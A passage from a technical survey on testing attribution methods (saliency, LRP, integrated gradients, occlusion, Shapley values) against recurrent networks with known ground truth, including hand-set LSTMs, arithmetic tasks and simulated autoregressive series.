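The LSTM was barely better than chance with the early box. It had not learned to use the early steps, so a saliency map that omits them may be accurate, even though this looks like the clearest failure of saliency. The middle box is better evidence of failure. Only the box carries information about the class, so an LSTM with 98.6% accuracy must have used it, yet the saliency map has no measurable overlap with the box.

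Forget gates cannot explain all of the low scores. The network with mean pooling averages the hidden states of all steps before the final layer, which gives the gradient a direct path to early steps. It solved the early box, yet its overlap was only 0.007. The overlap measure may be partly responsible, since it depends on the size of the gradients as well as their position, and a confident classifier can have tiny gradients everywhere. Ismail and colleagues also report a distance from the ideal map, on which a blank map would score 1. The plain LSTM scored 1.006, 1.003 and 0.985 on the three boxes.

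A further experiment moved the box through time in five stages. Saliency from plain and bidirectional LSTMs highlighted the box only when it appeared late in the sequence.

Researchers tested saliency on an LSTM that had certainly learned to classify brain scans. Volunteers performed a task and then rested, and the LSTM had to identify the task from the whole recording. Models trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so that period contained no useful information. Yet more than 70% of the LSTM's most salient tenth of inputs came from it. Removing that tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the inputs that a network with input-cell attention had marked as salient lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The LSTM had therefore used information that its own saliency map did not mark.

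#### Two remedies

Input-cell attention, the remedy in the 2019 paper, gives the LSTM cell weighted averages of all inputs up to step $t$ instead of $x_t$ alone. A small attention network computes the weights. The last step then has a direct gradient path to every earlier input. When Ismail and colleagues used the attention only in the last ten steps, saliency reached further back than in a plain LSTM but still faded.

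Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, keep the architecture and change the training. In each round, they find the inputs with the smallest gradients, replace them with random values and run the network again. The loss adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs to the usual classification error, so the network learns to ignore inputs with small gradients. They repeat the test with early, middle and late boxes on an LSTM and find that the bias towards late steps is gone.

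Removing the bias did not make the maps precise. Across ten datasets with planted signals, all six attribution methods tested on the plain LSTM had lower weighted precision than a random ranking, both before and after guided training. The shortfall for integrated gradients shrank from 0.083 to 0.024, while that for the simple gradient grew from 0.113 to 0.119. With both input-cell attention and guided training, integrated gradients scored 0.245 above random.

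Both remedies produce a different network with its own dependence on the past. They help someone who can still choose the model, but they cannot correct the saliency map of an LSTM already in use.

### Decay across lags, from constant gates to the LSTM

How quickly the influence of the past fades also depends on the kind of gate. Livi's study, first posted in December 2025 and revised in August 2026, trains five recurrent networks on a task with six known lags between 64 and 768. The inputs are independent over time, and the target is a weighted sum of past inputs plus noise, with weights from 0.60 at lag 64 to 0.16 at lag 768.

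Three of the networks are simplified GRUs that share the update $h_t = (1-s_t) \odot h_{t-1} + s_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$ and differ only in the gate $s_t$. Livi measures an "envelope" for each network, the total strength of the training signals that reach the parameters from a given lag. He uses the envelope and the noise to derive a learnability window, the longest lag at which the signal can still be distinguished from the noise after a given number of training sequences.

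| Network | Gate | Fitted decay of the envelope | Window with 25,600 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstGate | one fixed number | halves every 14 steps | 316 |
| SharedGate | one number per step, the same for all units | halves every 10 steps | 162 |
| DiagGate | one gate per unit | falls to about 35% when the lag doubles | 687 |
| GRU | update and reset gates per unit | falls to about 52% when the lag doubles | 763 |
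| LSTM | three gates per unit | halves roughly every 170 steps | 768, the longest lag measured |

Memory becomes much longer when each unit has its own gate. Some units can then forget quickly while others retain information for hundreds of steps, and the mixture fades more slowly than any single exponential. In the LSTM, most units had a time scale of about two steps, and a few very slow ones accounted for the memory at long lags. Making a gate respond to the data does not lengthen memory by itself, since SharedGate decays faster than ConstGate.

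These curves are not lag weights, because they average over sequences and positions, which hides changes from window to window, and they include the optimizer's step sizes. For the GRU, the optimizer amplified the longest lags nearly four times as much as the shortest. A window that reaches a given lag also does not prove that the forecast uses that lag. ConstGate's window reaches lag 316, where its fitted envelope is below a millionth of its value at lag 4. The study does not claim that any of the networks fits the task well, so the six known weights cannot be used as ground truth for what the networks learned.

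### How much of the answer key survives

The table orders the model classes by what a benchmark designer can still write down before running any attribution method.

| Model class | What one can write down | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AR and VAR models | one weight per lag, the coefficient | nothing |
| Linear recurrence | one weight per lag, $CA^{k-1}B$ | nothing |
| Constant gates, nonlinear candidate | a fixed decay rate for stored content | fixed slopes, because the candidate is nonlinear |
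| Gates set by inputs only | one weight per lag for each window | the effect of inputs through the gates |
| Gates set by the hidden state | one weight per candidate for each window, after running the network | the gate effects, and the share of each observation in each candidate |

With constant gates and no tanh, ConstGate is a linear recurrence with $A = (1-s)I + sU$, so it has fixed lag weights. With the tanh but no recurrent matrix in the candidate, each lag $k$ contributes $s(1-s)^{k-1}\tanh(Wx_{t-k}+b)$ to the state used to forecast $x_t$. These contributions add up, but the exact answer for each lag is a curve instead of a number. If the candidate also depends on the hidden state, the tanh mixes observations from different lags.

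Arras and colleagues propose LSTM variants that rank higher in this table. In one variant, the forget gate is fixed at 1, the candidate depends only on the current input, and the other gates depend only on the hidden state. LRP then assigns relevance to an observation only through the candidate. It leaves out the observation's effect on later gates through the hidden state.

The simplest variant has no gates, and its cell adds up a function of each input. Each input's contribution to the cell is therefore exact, but the final sum does not depend on the order of the inputs. A single layer of this kind cannot treat lag 1 differently from lag 2 unless the inputs include the time, so it lacks the lag structure that a forecaster needs.

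For an ordinary LSTM or GRU, two kinds of exact answer remain. One is the result of an intervention, which is the network's new output when we change a value and hold the rest of the window fixed. This needs no rule for dividing credit, but it applies only to that change in that window. The other is the Shapley value, computed over all subsets of a short window with a stated baseline. For the three-step cell with $f_t = \sigma(2x_t)$ and a baseline of zero, eight runs give the exact values.

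| Window, oldest first | Score | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | weight times value | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 1, 1, 1 | Shapley value | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 1, −1, 1 | weight times value | 1.00 | −0.88 | 0.10 |
| 1, −1, 1 | Shapley value | 0.86 | −0.83 | 0.20 |

Both scores add up to the output, apart from rounding. In the first window, the newest observation has a Shapley value above its content of 1 because it also opens the gate for the two older observations. In the second window, opening the gate lets a negative total through, so the newest observation's Shapley value drops to 0.86.

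Exact Shapley values are feasible only for short windows, because even ten steps of one variable take 1,024 runs. The values depend on the baseline as much as on the network. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, every lag in the window 1, 1, 1 gets a value of zero.

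## Tests on LSTMs with hand-set weights

A trained LSTM provides no ground truth for attribution because nobody chose what its gates do. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting every weight by hand. The networks have the usual gates and solve their tasks perfectly, and Hao knew which algorithm each one used before running any attribution method.

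### Three tasks and four networks

The inputs are strings of symbols, not measurements. Each symbol enters as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which symbol it is. Hao set three tasks and stated the expected attributions for each:

- Counting: does the string contain more *a*s than *b*s? All symbols should get scores of about the same size, with opposite signs for *a* and *b*.
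- Subsequences: does the string contain *ab*, *bc*, *cd* or *dc*, in that order but with any number of symbols in between? A symbol should get a nonzero score only if it belongs to one of these pairs.
- Bracket prediction: which closing bracket must come next in a string of round and square brackets? The last unclosed bracket should get the largest score.

One network solves the counting task with a single counter. Two networks solve the subsequence task. One uses seven counters, and the other simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input. The fourth network predicts brackets with a stack, a list in which only the top item is directly available.

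#### The one-unit counter

The counting network has one cell-state unit. Hao gives all three gates a constant input of $m = 50$, and $\sigma(50)$ is almost exactly 1, so at each step the cell keeps its previous value and adds the full candidate value. The candidate is $\tanh(u)$ for an *a* and $-\tanh(u)$ for a *b*. With $u = 0.5$, each *a* adds 0.46 to the cell and each *b* subtracts 0.46.

For the string *aaabb*, the cell state goes through 0.46, 0.92, 1.39, 0.92 and 0.46. The score of the True class is the final hidden state, $\tanh(0.46) = 0.43$. The False class has a constant score of 0.22 by the formula in Hao's main text, or 0.23 by the one in the appendix. Either constant works, because the True score is 0 when the string has as many *a*s as *b*s and at least 0.43 when it has more *a*s.

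This network is simple enough to work out the attributions by hand:

| Method | Each *a* in *aaabb* | Each *b* | Sum over the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.43 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Saliency, as Hao computes it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | −0.43 | 0.43 |
| LRP | 0.43 | −0.43 | 0.43 |

The zeros for saliency arise because Hao sums the signed slopes of each symbol's two input entries, 0.32 and −0.32, which cancel. Summing absolute values would give every symbol 0.64, which has the expected size but loses the sign.

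#### Counters, states and a stack

In the seven-counter network, four counters record how often each letter has appeared. The other three count each *b*, *c* or *d* that completes a pair. The input gate of the counter for *ab* is $\sigma(2m h_a - m)$, where $h_a$ is the tanh of the counter for *a*. This gate stays shut until an *a* has appeared, so an earlier *a* affects the result only by opening a gate.

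The automaton network relies on gates even more. It has one hidden unit for every combination of state and latest symbol, and its forget gate clears the cell at each step. The candidate marks all units that match the new symbol, and the input gate, which uses the previous hidden state, lets through only the one that the automaton's rules allow. Symbols before the last one therefore affect the output only through the input gate.

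The stack network stores round brackets as 1 and square ones as −1. When a bracket closes, the network finds the next item down by adding up the stored items with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, multiplying the sum by $m$ and applying tanh. The highest item outweighs all those below it combined, so the result has that item's sign.

### Which heatmaps matched the expectation

Hao displayed the scores as heatmaps, with a colour for each symbol, and judged most of them by eye.

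| Network | Occlusion | Saliency | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | right signs, unequal sizes | all zero | as expected | as expected | zero for balanced beginnings |
| Subsequences, counters | misses an *a* if another would do | higher towards the end | misses an *a* if another would do | finds the pairs | misses the first letter of a pair |
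| Subsequences, automaton | marks irrelevant letters | last symbol only | last symbol only | no clear pattern | last symbol only |
| Brackets, stack | inconsistent | all zero | all zero | all zero | finds the matching bracket |

Only gradient times input and integrated gradients on the counting task fully met Hao's expectations.

LRP gives these results on both subsequence networks because Hao used a rule like LRP-all, which gives gates no relevance. In the counter network, the first letter of a pair acts only on a gate, so it scores zero. The same is true of all earlier letters in the automaton network. The deletion test on film reviews had favoured this rule, but here it gives no relevance to nearly everything the network uses.

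Occlusion fails on the automaton network because its baseline is a vector of zeros. Replacing a letter with this vector sets the hidden state to zero, which the network treats as the start of a new string. Occluding the *c* in *aacb* therefore also erases both *a*s. The remaining *b* forms no pair, so the irrelevant *c* gets a high score. In the counter networks, the same vector leaves the counters unchanged.

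In the stack network, saturation makes the gradients nearly zero. If $m$ is 50 and a bracket remains open, the input to the tanh that sets the top item has an absolute value of at least 38, where the slope is about $10^{-33}$ or less.

That explains the blank heatmaps for saliency and gradient times input but not the one for integrated gradients. When the next bracket is square, the score for that class is 0.76, compared with 0 for an all-zero input. By completeness, exact integrated gradients must sum to 0.76, so they cannot all be zero. Software approximates the integral by adding up slopes at a limited number of points. These points can easily miss the tiny stretch near the baseline where almost all of the change in output occurs, so the blank heatmap is an approximation error.

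### How saturation changes the scores

#### Blank scores from LRP

On the counting task, LRP gives a score of zero to every symbol in a prefix with equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s, so in *aabbb* the last *b* gets all the relevance. Hao suspected that this happens because the cell state returns to exactly zero, and tested the idea by lowering $m$ so that the gates leak slightly. Each network then classified 1,000 random strings that had at least one such prefix.

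| $m$ | Gate value | Average cell state at balance | Accuracy | Strings with blank LRP scores for balanced beginnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.00874 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 0.998 | −0.00132 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 8 | 1.000 | −0.000181 | 100% | 42.1% |
| 10 | 1.000 | −0.0000246 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 12 | 1.000 | −0.00000333 | 100% | 99.8% |

The stabilizing constant of 0.001 in LRP's denominator helps explain the trend. It multiplies the scores of a balanced beginning by $|c|/(|c| + 0.001)$, where $c$ is the cell state at balance. This factor is 0.90 at $m = 4$ and 0.003 at $m = 12$.

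A network with $m = 6$ classifies almost as well as one with $m = 12$ but rarely produces blank scores, so the blank scores depend more on numerical precision than on the counting algorithm.

#### Steeper candidates

Hao also varied $u$ in the seven-counter network and compared heatmaps for the string *accb*. The True-class scores below are Hao's, and the other values follow from the published weights.

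| $u$ | Gate that admits the *b* | Score of the True class | Gradient times input, *a* | Gradient times input, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.151 | 3.46 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.533 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.581 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.642 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.762 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Hao describes all these networks as identical classifiers, but the one with $u = 0.6$ wrongly rejects a string that contains *ab*. Its gate is only 28% open, so the True class scores 0.151 while the False class scores at least 0.24.

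The remaining rows show how fragile gradient times input is. Raising $u$ from 0.7 to 0.8 leaves the classification unchanged but reduces the score of the *a* from 0.24 to almost zero, even though the string has only one *a* and the classification depends on it. So gradient times input gives zero to both *a*s in *aacb* because the gate is saturated, not because either *a* alone would be enough.

### Implementation invariance

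Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed implementation invariance, which requires an attribution method to give the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function, however they are built. Gradient-based methods satisfy it because two such networks have the same gradients with respect to the input.

The two subsequence networks classify every string identically but get very different heatmaps. This doesn't violate the requirement, because the methods explain a class's score, not the final decision, and the two networks' scores differ. The counter network gives *acb* a True score of 0.53 and *acbb* 0.83, since the second *b* completes another pair. The automaton network gives both strings 0.64.

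Hao makes a stronger argument from the networks with $u$ set to 8, 16 and 64. Their counters move in steps that differ by less than 0.001, yet integrated gradients gave them visibly different heatmaps. The networks are technically different functions, but Hao concludes that the idea behind implementation invariance still fails in practice.

The exact integral contradicts this. On the path from the all-zero input, a letter at a fraction $\alpha$ of full strength produces a candidate of $\tanh(u\alpha)$, so with a larger $u$ the network goes through the same changes earlier on the path. At all three settings, the exact score of the *a* is about 0.50, the *b* gets the rest of the 0.76, and each *c* gets zero. With $u = 64$, the gate opens after 1% of the path, so a sum over a few dozen points can miss it. The differences between Hao's heatmaps most likely come from this approximation, and comparing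 the sum of the scores with 0.762 would reveal the error.

Even exact scores can divide credit unevenly. At Hao's usual setting of $u = 0.7$, the *a* gets 0.49 and the *b* only 0.04, although the network needs both. The gate opens suddenly, late on the path, and integrated gradients attributes that jump to the *a*.

### Removing symbols in order of score

To compare the methods numerically, Hao took 100 random strings that each contained at least one of the four pairs. Hao repeatedly deleted the symbol with the highest score and recomputed the scores until no pair was left. A good method should need few deletions.

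| Method | Share of the string deleted, counter network | Share deleted, automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible order | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible order on the counter network but did little better than random on the automaton network. The poor result could again be partly due to approximating the integral, because the automaton's gates are also very steep. The other gradient-based methods and LRP cannot do better on that network because they score only the last symbol.

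Occlusion did best on the automaton network even though its heatmaps are misleading. It gives nonzero scores to some irrelevant letters, but also to letters whose deletion breaks a pair. A method does well on this test if its scores give a useful order for deleting letters. Like removal tests in general, the test does not measure whether the size of each score is correct.

### Is the expected heatmap correct?

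In *aacb*, either *a* forms a pair with the *b*, so Hao expects both to score above zero. Occlusion scores each of them near zero, which Hao counts as a failure. But occlusion measures the effect of removing one element, and removing one *a* leaves the answer unchanged, so zero is the correct score by that measure.

Shapley values would give a third answer. Here the output counts as 1 if the known letters include the *b* and at least one *a*, and as 0 otherwise. The *b* gets 2/3 because it completes a pair unless it is added first. Each *a* gets 1/6 because it completes a pair only in the order "*b*, this *a*, the other *a*". All three relevant letters get values above zero, as Hao expects, but the *b* gets four times as much as either *a*.

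Bracket prediction raises a similar question. After `( [ ]`, the next closing bracket must be round. Without the `]`, it would have to be square, so the `]` matters too. Under Hao's criterion, the `]` may have a nonzero score but not the largest one. This choice does not follow from the network's algorithm.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) had to make the same kind of choice for a set of small tests, most of them on feed-forward networks with hand-set weights. One network returns 1 if at least one input is true and −1 otherwise. If two inputs are true, the answer key gives each a score of 1, whereas occlusion would give both zero. In another test, a switch determines the weight of a numeric input, much as an LSTM gate does. The key removes the numeric input first, so that input gets all the credit and the switch gets none. Integrated gradients matched this key exactly on the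 hand-set network. A Shapley estimator had a mean squared error of 0.073, at least partly because Shapley values give the switch part of the joint effect.

Setting an LSTM's weights by hand determines what the model computes, but not how credit should be divided among its inputs. A method that divides credit by a different convention from the test's can fail even if it describes the network correctly.

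### How far hand-set networks resemble trained ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built convolutional image classifiers by hand in *AttributionLab*. They argue that one failure on such a model refutes the claim that a method works on the whole class of models it belongs to, while passing proves much less, since the method may still fail on other models. By this logic, the automaton network shows that LRP with zero relevance for gates is unreliable for LSTMs in general, but not how often the problem arises in trained LSTMs.

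Trained LSTMs use some of the same mechanisms as hand-set ones. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) found cell-state units acting as counters in LSTMs trained to recognise strings of *a*s followed by equally many *b*s, though their counts were slightly imprecise. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) compared a hand-built LSTM for this task, which is correct at any length, with the best trained one, which first failed at 73 *a*s.

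Trained LSTMs can saturate too. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) notes that straightforward solutions for exact counting in an LSTM require some saturated units, and none of its trained LSTMs recognised any of the longest test sequences. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024), however, the hidden states of trained LSTMs saturated sooner than counting required. Hand-set and trained LSTMs therefore differ in how much they saturate, and Hao's blank LRP scores are sensitive to that difference.

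Hand-set weights can also make a method look worse than it does on trained networks. On the either-input test, Lee and colleagues measured an error of 3.287 for gradient times input on the hand-set network and 0.066 on a trained one. On most other tests, the hand-set networks produced smaller errors. The trained networks did not compute exactly the intended function, so some of their measured error may come from attributions that accurately describe what they did compute.

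In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks to be both accurate and small. The resulting networks were transparent enough that some could be proved correct for every possible input. Such networks could provide known algorithms that were learned rather than written by hand, though they still differ from ordinary trained LSTMs.

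### Compiled models

Setting weights by hand is slow, and later researchers automated it for transformers. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns programs in RASP, a small language for describing transformer computations, into transformer weights. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collected 121 such programs with their compiled transformers. Researchers mainly use these models to test mechanistic interpretability methods, which are meant to recover the algorithm inside a network, and seldom to test attribution scores for individual inputs.

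Compiled weights also look unlike trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) addresses this by training transformers to implement a known circuit while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of ordinary models. It tests circuit-discovery methods, so its answer key lists internal components rather than inputs. There is some evidence that trained transformers contain simple programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues studied small transformers that worked on inputs longer than those they were trained on, and often recovered a simple program from them.

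Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied a network for the video game Breakout whose weights OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote directly, without training. Two language models independently translated the weights back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero, and some were as large as 1,000. A trained network for the same game used nearly all its weights, and they were all below 9. Goworek and colleagues suggest using networks written by language models as varied test cases for interpretability, but caution that it is not established how relevant they are to trained networks.

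Comparable collections with answer keys for attribution are hard to find for recurrent and state-space models. *READ* (2026), an attribution method for selective state-space models, unrolls the recurrence much as Ali and colleagues do for Mamba. Its evaluation measures faithfulness and localisation on video classifiers but does not compare attribution scores with a known algorithm. Weighted automata, which read a sequence and return a number, are another possible source of exact answers. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) identifies cases in which their Shapley values are efficient to compute.

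### From symbols to measurements

Some of Hao's results depend on the inputs being symbols. Signed slopes cancel because each letter has several input entries, which does not happen when each time step has one number. In a time series, zero can be an ordinary measurement, whereas a vector of zeros does not represent any letter. Measurements can also change slightly, which letters cannot, so the near-zero slope of a saturated gate correctly reflects that a slightly different reading would not change the forecast.

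The problem of history that acts only through gates does carry over. Suppose a forecaster returns the newest value only if the value at lag 5 is above 1:

$$F = \sigma\big(50\,(x_{t-5} - 1)\big)\,x_{t-1}.$$

If the value at lag 5 is 2 and the newest value is 3, the forecast is 3.

| Method and baseline | Score of lag 5 | Score of lag 1 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, gates receive nothing | 0 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 3 |
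| Occlusion, baseline 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value, baseline 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Any of the last three, baseline 1.5 for lag 5 and 0 for lag 1 | 0 | 3 |

The baseline of 1.5 for lag 5 leaves the gate open, which hides the gate's effect. A numeric version of Hao's test therefore needs baselines on both sides of the threshold and enough integration points to detect where the gate opens.

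## Tests on networks trained on tasks with known dependence

Researchers can determine what a network computes by setting its weights by hand, but most networks that need explaining are trained. In another kind of test, researchers choose the rule that generates the data and train a network on examples, though the network may learn a different rule.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a sequence. Each time step has two entries, one of which is zero. At two random steps the number is in the first entry. At all other steps it is in the second entry, and the network should ignore it. In the sequence

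$$(0,\,0.7),\ (0.9,\,0),\ (0,\,0.5),\ (0.6,\,0),\ (0,\,0.8)$$

the relevant numbers are $n_a = 0.9$ and $n_b = 0.6$, so the target is 1.5 for addition and 0.3 for subtraction.

Older versions of this task mark the relevant numbers with a separate flag. Arras and colleagues left the flag out because it is unclear what score a flag should get. They expect scores that rise and fall with $n_a$ and with $n_b$ or $-n_b$, and zeros everywhere else.

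Arras and colleagues trained 50 single-unit LSTMs per task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14 steps. Each LSTM has 17 weights: four for each of the three gates, four for the candidate, and one for the output. The numbers were positive or negative in the addition task, with magnitudes from 0.5 to 1, and always positive in the subtraction task. The mean squared error was below 0.0001 on both tasks.

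The table gives the average correlation between each relevant number and its score, and the two relevant steps' share of the total absolute score. Contextual decomposition is a method for LSTMs that uses linear approximations of the activation functions to split the network's state into one chosen step's contribution and that of all other steps.

| Method | Addition: $n_a$ | Addition: $n_b$ | Share | Subtraction: $n_a$ | Subtraction: $n_b$ | Share |
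|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98% |
| LRP-all | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99% |
| Occlusion | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49% |
| LRP-half | 0.290 | 0.515 | 54% | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42% |
| LRP-abs | 0.070 | 0.124 | 18% | 0.012 | −0.230 | 15% |
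| LRP-prop | 0.008 | 0.101 | 18% | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15% |

On subtraction, LRP-abs and LRP-prop do no better than spreading scores evenly over the sequence, which would put 14% to 15% on the two relevant steps.

#### Why addition is easier

An LSTM can add the two numbers with nearly constant gates. The forget gate stays near 1, the candidate is roughly proportional to the first entry, and the cell accumulates the total. Such a network is almost linear, and gradient times input and occlusion with a zero baseline both return $n_a$ and $n_b$ on a linear model.

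The other three LRP rules fail even here because they send relevance into gates that carry no information about the numbers. LRP-half loses half of the remaining relevance at every forget gate, which probably explains why LRP-half does better on $n_b$, which has fewer steps after it than $n_a$.

Subtraction requires the network to keep track of order. A number three steps from the end counts as positive if the other relevant number comes later and negative if it comes earlier. No fixed list of lag weights can do this, so the network's response to the second number must depend on its hidden state. For any given pair of positions, the output is still linear in the two numbers, so the expected scores remain simple.

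#### Why occlusion fails on subtraction

Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because the networks always received two relevant numbers during training and become unreliable when one is missing. This can explain errors at the two relevant steps, but not the three quarters of the total score that falls on the other steps, because removing an irrelevant number leaves both relevant ones in place.

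A likely reason is that occlusion replaces a step with (0, 0), which never occurs in the data. In the subtraction task, the second entry of an irrelevant step is always at least 0.5, so a gate can use it as a signal to leave the cell unchanged. Setting the entry to zero removes that signal. In the addition task, irrelevant numbers can have either sign, which makes them much less useful to a gate. Gradient times input would not detect the signal if the gate is saturated, because a small change to an irrelevant number would leave the gate closed.

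If this is what happened, the occlusion scores correctly describe how the networks respond to an impossible input. Replacing each number with 0.75, the middle of the allowed range, would avoid the problem. The correct scores would then be $n_a - 0.75$ and $0.75 - n_b$, which still correlate perfectly with the two numbers and add up to $n_a - n_b$, so the test works with either baseline.

Contextual decomposition fails instead because saturated gates make its linear approximations inaccurate, according to Arras and colleagues. Its results also differ widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 0.39 for the correlation with $n_a$, although all 50 networks subtract almost perfectly.

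#### Larger networks and gates that carry information

A method that passes with one memory cell may not pass with more. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues report that LRP-all does worse on the arithmetic tasks as they add memory cells. They suggest that the gates of larger networks may store the numbers themselves.

A gate can carry the value of an input number $n$ when the candidate is constant. For example, if the candidate is fixed at 1 and the input gate is $\sigma(n)$, the cell receives 0.62 for $n = 0.5$ and 0.73 for $n = 1$, which later layers can rescale. LRP-all assigns all the relevance to the candidate, so $n$ gets none. This works most easily with positive numbers because a gate cannot change sign, and Arras and colleagues note that it can also happen in an addition task if all the numbers are positive.

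They found a clearer case in a small game where an agent moves along a line and collects coins. Coins count only after the agent has picked up a money bag, and the reward comes at the end. They trained a simplified LSTM, whose input gate depends only on the hidden state, to predict the reward. LRP-all gave the money bag no relevance, while LRP-half and LRP-prop gave relevance to both the bag and the moves that led to it. The network had stored that the agent had the bag and used this to open the input gate of a coin counter.

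Training thus produced the same kind of structure that Hao built by hand. The LRP rules also rank in the opposite order from the arithmetic test, though the evidence is plots of individual episodes. The game illustrates why Arras, Osman and colleagues call their arithmetic test necessary but not sufficient.

### Recovering the lags of a simulated series

The arithmetic tasks have almost no noise, whereas Cardenas and colleagues tested their relevance measures on noisy series of 1,000 points each, using the first 800 for training. One measure is how much the forecasts change, or how much the error rises, after replacing a single lag with a plausible value. The other is a Shapley value for the reduction in error. They applied both to automatically selected ARMA models and to neural networks, and presented the results as plots.

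On the AR(3) series with coefficients 0.4, 0 and −0.5, lags 1 and 3 had by far the largest scores in a two-layer LSTM that read nine past values. In the fitted ARMA model, the score of lag 2 was close to zero. How impressive this is depends on the correlations in the series. Writing $\rho_k$ for the correlation between values $k$ steps apart, the AR equation gives

$$\rho_1 = 0.4 - 0.5\rho_2, \qquad \rho_2 = 0.4\rho_1 - 0.5\rho_1 = -0.1\rho_1,$$

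and later correlations follow from $\rho_k = 0.4\rho_{k-1} - 0.5\rho_{k-3}$.

| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 | Lag 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with the current value | 0.42 | −0.04 | −0.52 | −0.42 | −0.15 |

Lag 2 is almost uncorrelated with the current value, so a score based purely on correlation would also give it nearly zero. The low score of lag 4 in the LSTM is stronger evidence for the measures than that of lag 2, because lag 4 has zero weight but about the same correlation as lag 1.

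The earlier AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.9 would be an even harder test, because lags 2 and 3 have zero weight but correlate with the current value at 0.81 and 0.73. A method that confuses direct with indirect dependence would be very unlikely to pass.

The test could also check the size of the scores. If the replacement value for a lag comes from a regression on the other lags, the lag's score in a linear model is its squared coefficient times the residual variance of that regression. For an LSTM that had learned the AR(3) equation exactly, the score based on changes in the forecast would be 0.16 times the noise variance at lag 1, 0.22 times the noise variance at lag 3, and zero at every other lag.

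#### A moving-average series and a switching series

Cardenas and colleagues' ARMA(3,3) series has the same autoregressive coefficients plus moving-average coefficients of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. Its forecast weights at the first five lags are 0.60, 0.28, −0.70, −0.03 and 0.26. Lag 2 therefore affects the forecast even though its autoregressive coefficient is zero. The measures correctly gave it a small but noticeable score in the fitted ARMA model.

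The third series switches between two regimes depending on the sign of the value at lag 12:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= 0.15 + v\,x_{t-1}x_{t-12} + w_1\tanh x_{t-1} + w_{12}\tanh x_{t-12} + w_{13}\tanh x_{t-13},\\
x_t &= \tanh z_t + \varepsilon_t .
\end{aligned}
$$

When $x_{t-12}$ is positive, $w_1 = 0.3$, $w_{12} = -0.9$, $w_{13} = 0.45$ and $v = 0.6$. Otherwise, $w_1 = 0.9$, $w_{12} = -0.3$, $w_{13} = 0.15$ and $v = 0.15$. So the value at lag 12 acts much like a gate. When the newest value is near zero, the slope of $z_t$ with respect to it falls from about 0.89 to 0.36 as the lag-12 value moves from −0.1 to 0.1.

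Lags 1, 12 and 13 had the highest scores in a convolutional network that read 48 past values, and the fitted ARMA model also gave noticeable scores mainly to these lags. For the ARMA model, the form of the model largely determines this outcome. The automatic procedure chose one ordinary autoregressive term $\phi$ and one seasonal term $\Phi$, which gives the forecast

$$\hat{x}_t = \phi x_{t-1} + \Phi x_{t-12} - \phi\Phi x_{t-13}$$

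for a series with mean zero. Only lags 1, 12 and 13 can have weights in this model, so the scores confirm that the measures can read a linear model but not that they can explain the switch.

It is also unclear whether the network learned the switch. Its test error was 0.479, higher than the linear model's 0.470. Separate scores for windows with positive and negative values at lag 12 would help determine this, since a network that had learned the switch should respond differently to the newest value in the two groups.

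### Recovering lags from a multi-step forecast

The lag test in *Temporal Functional Circuits* has a different problem. It uses a series with weights of 0.6 at lag 3 and 0.25 at lag 12. The forecaster adds the output of a linear branch to that of a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which has a learnable curve on each connection instead of a single weight. A gate sets how much the KAN contributes. The paper's attribution method traces the KAN's output back to the lags.

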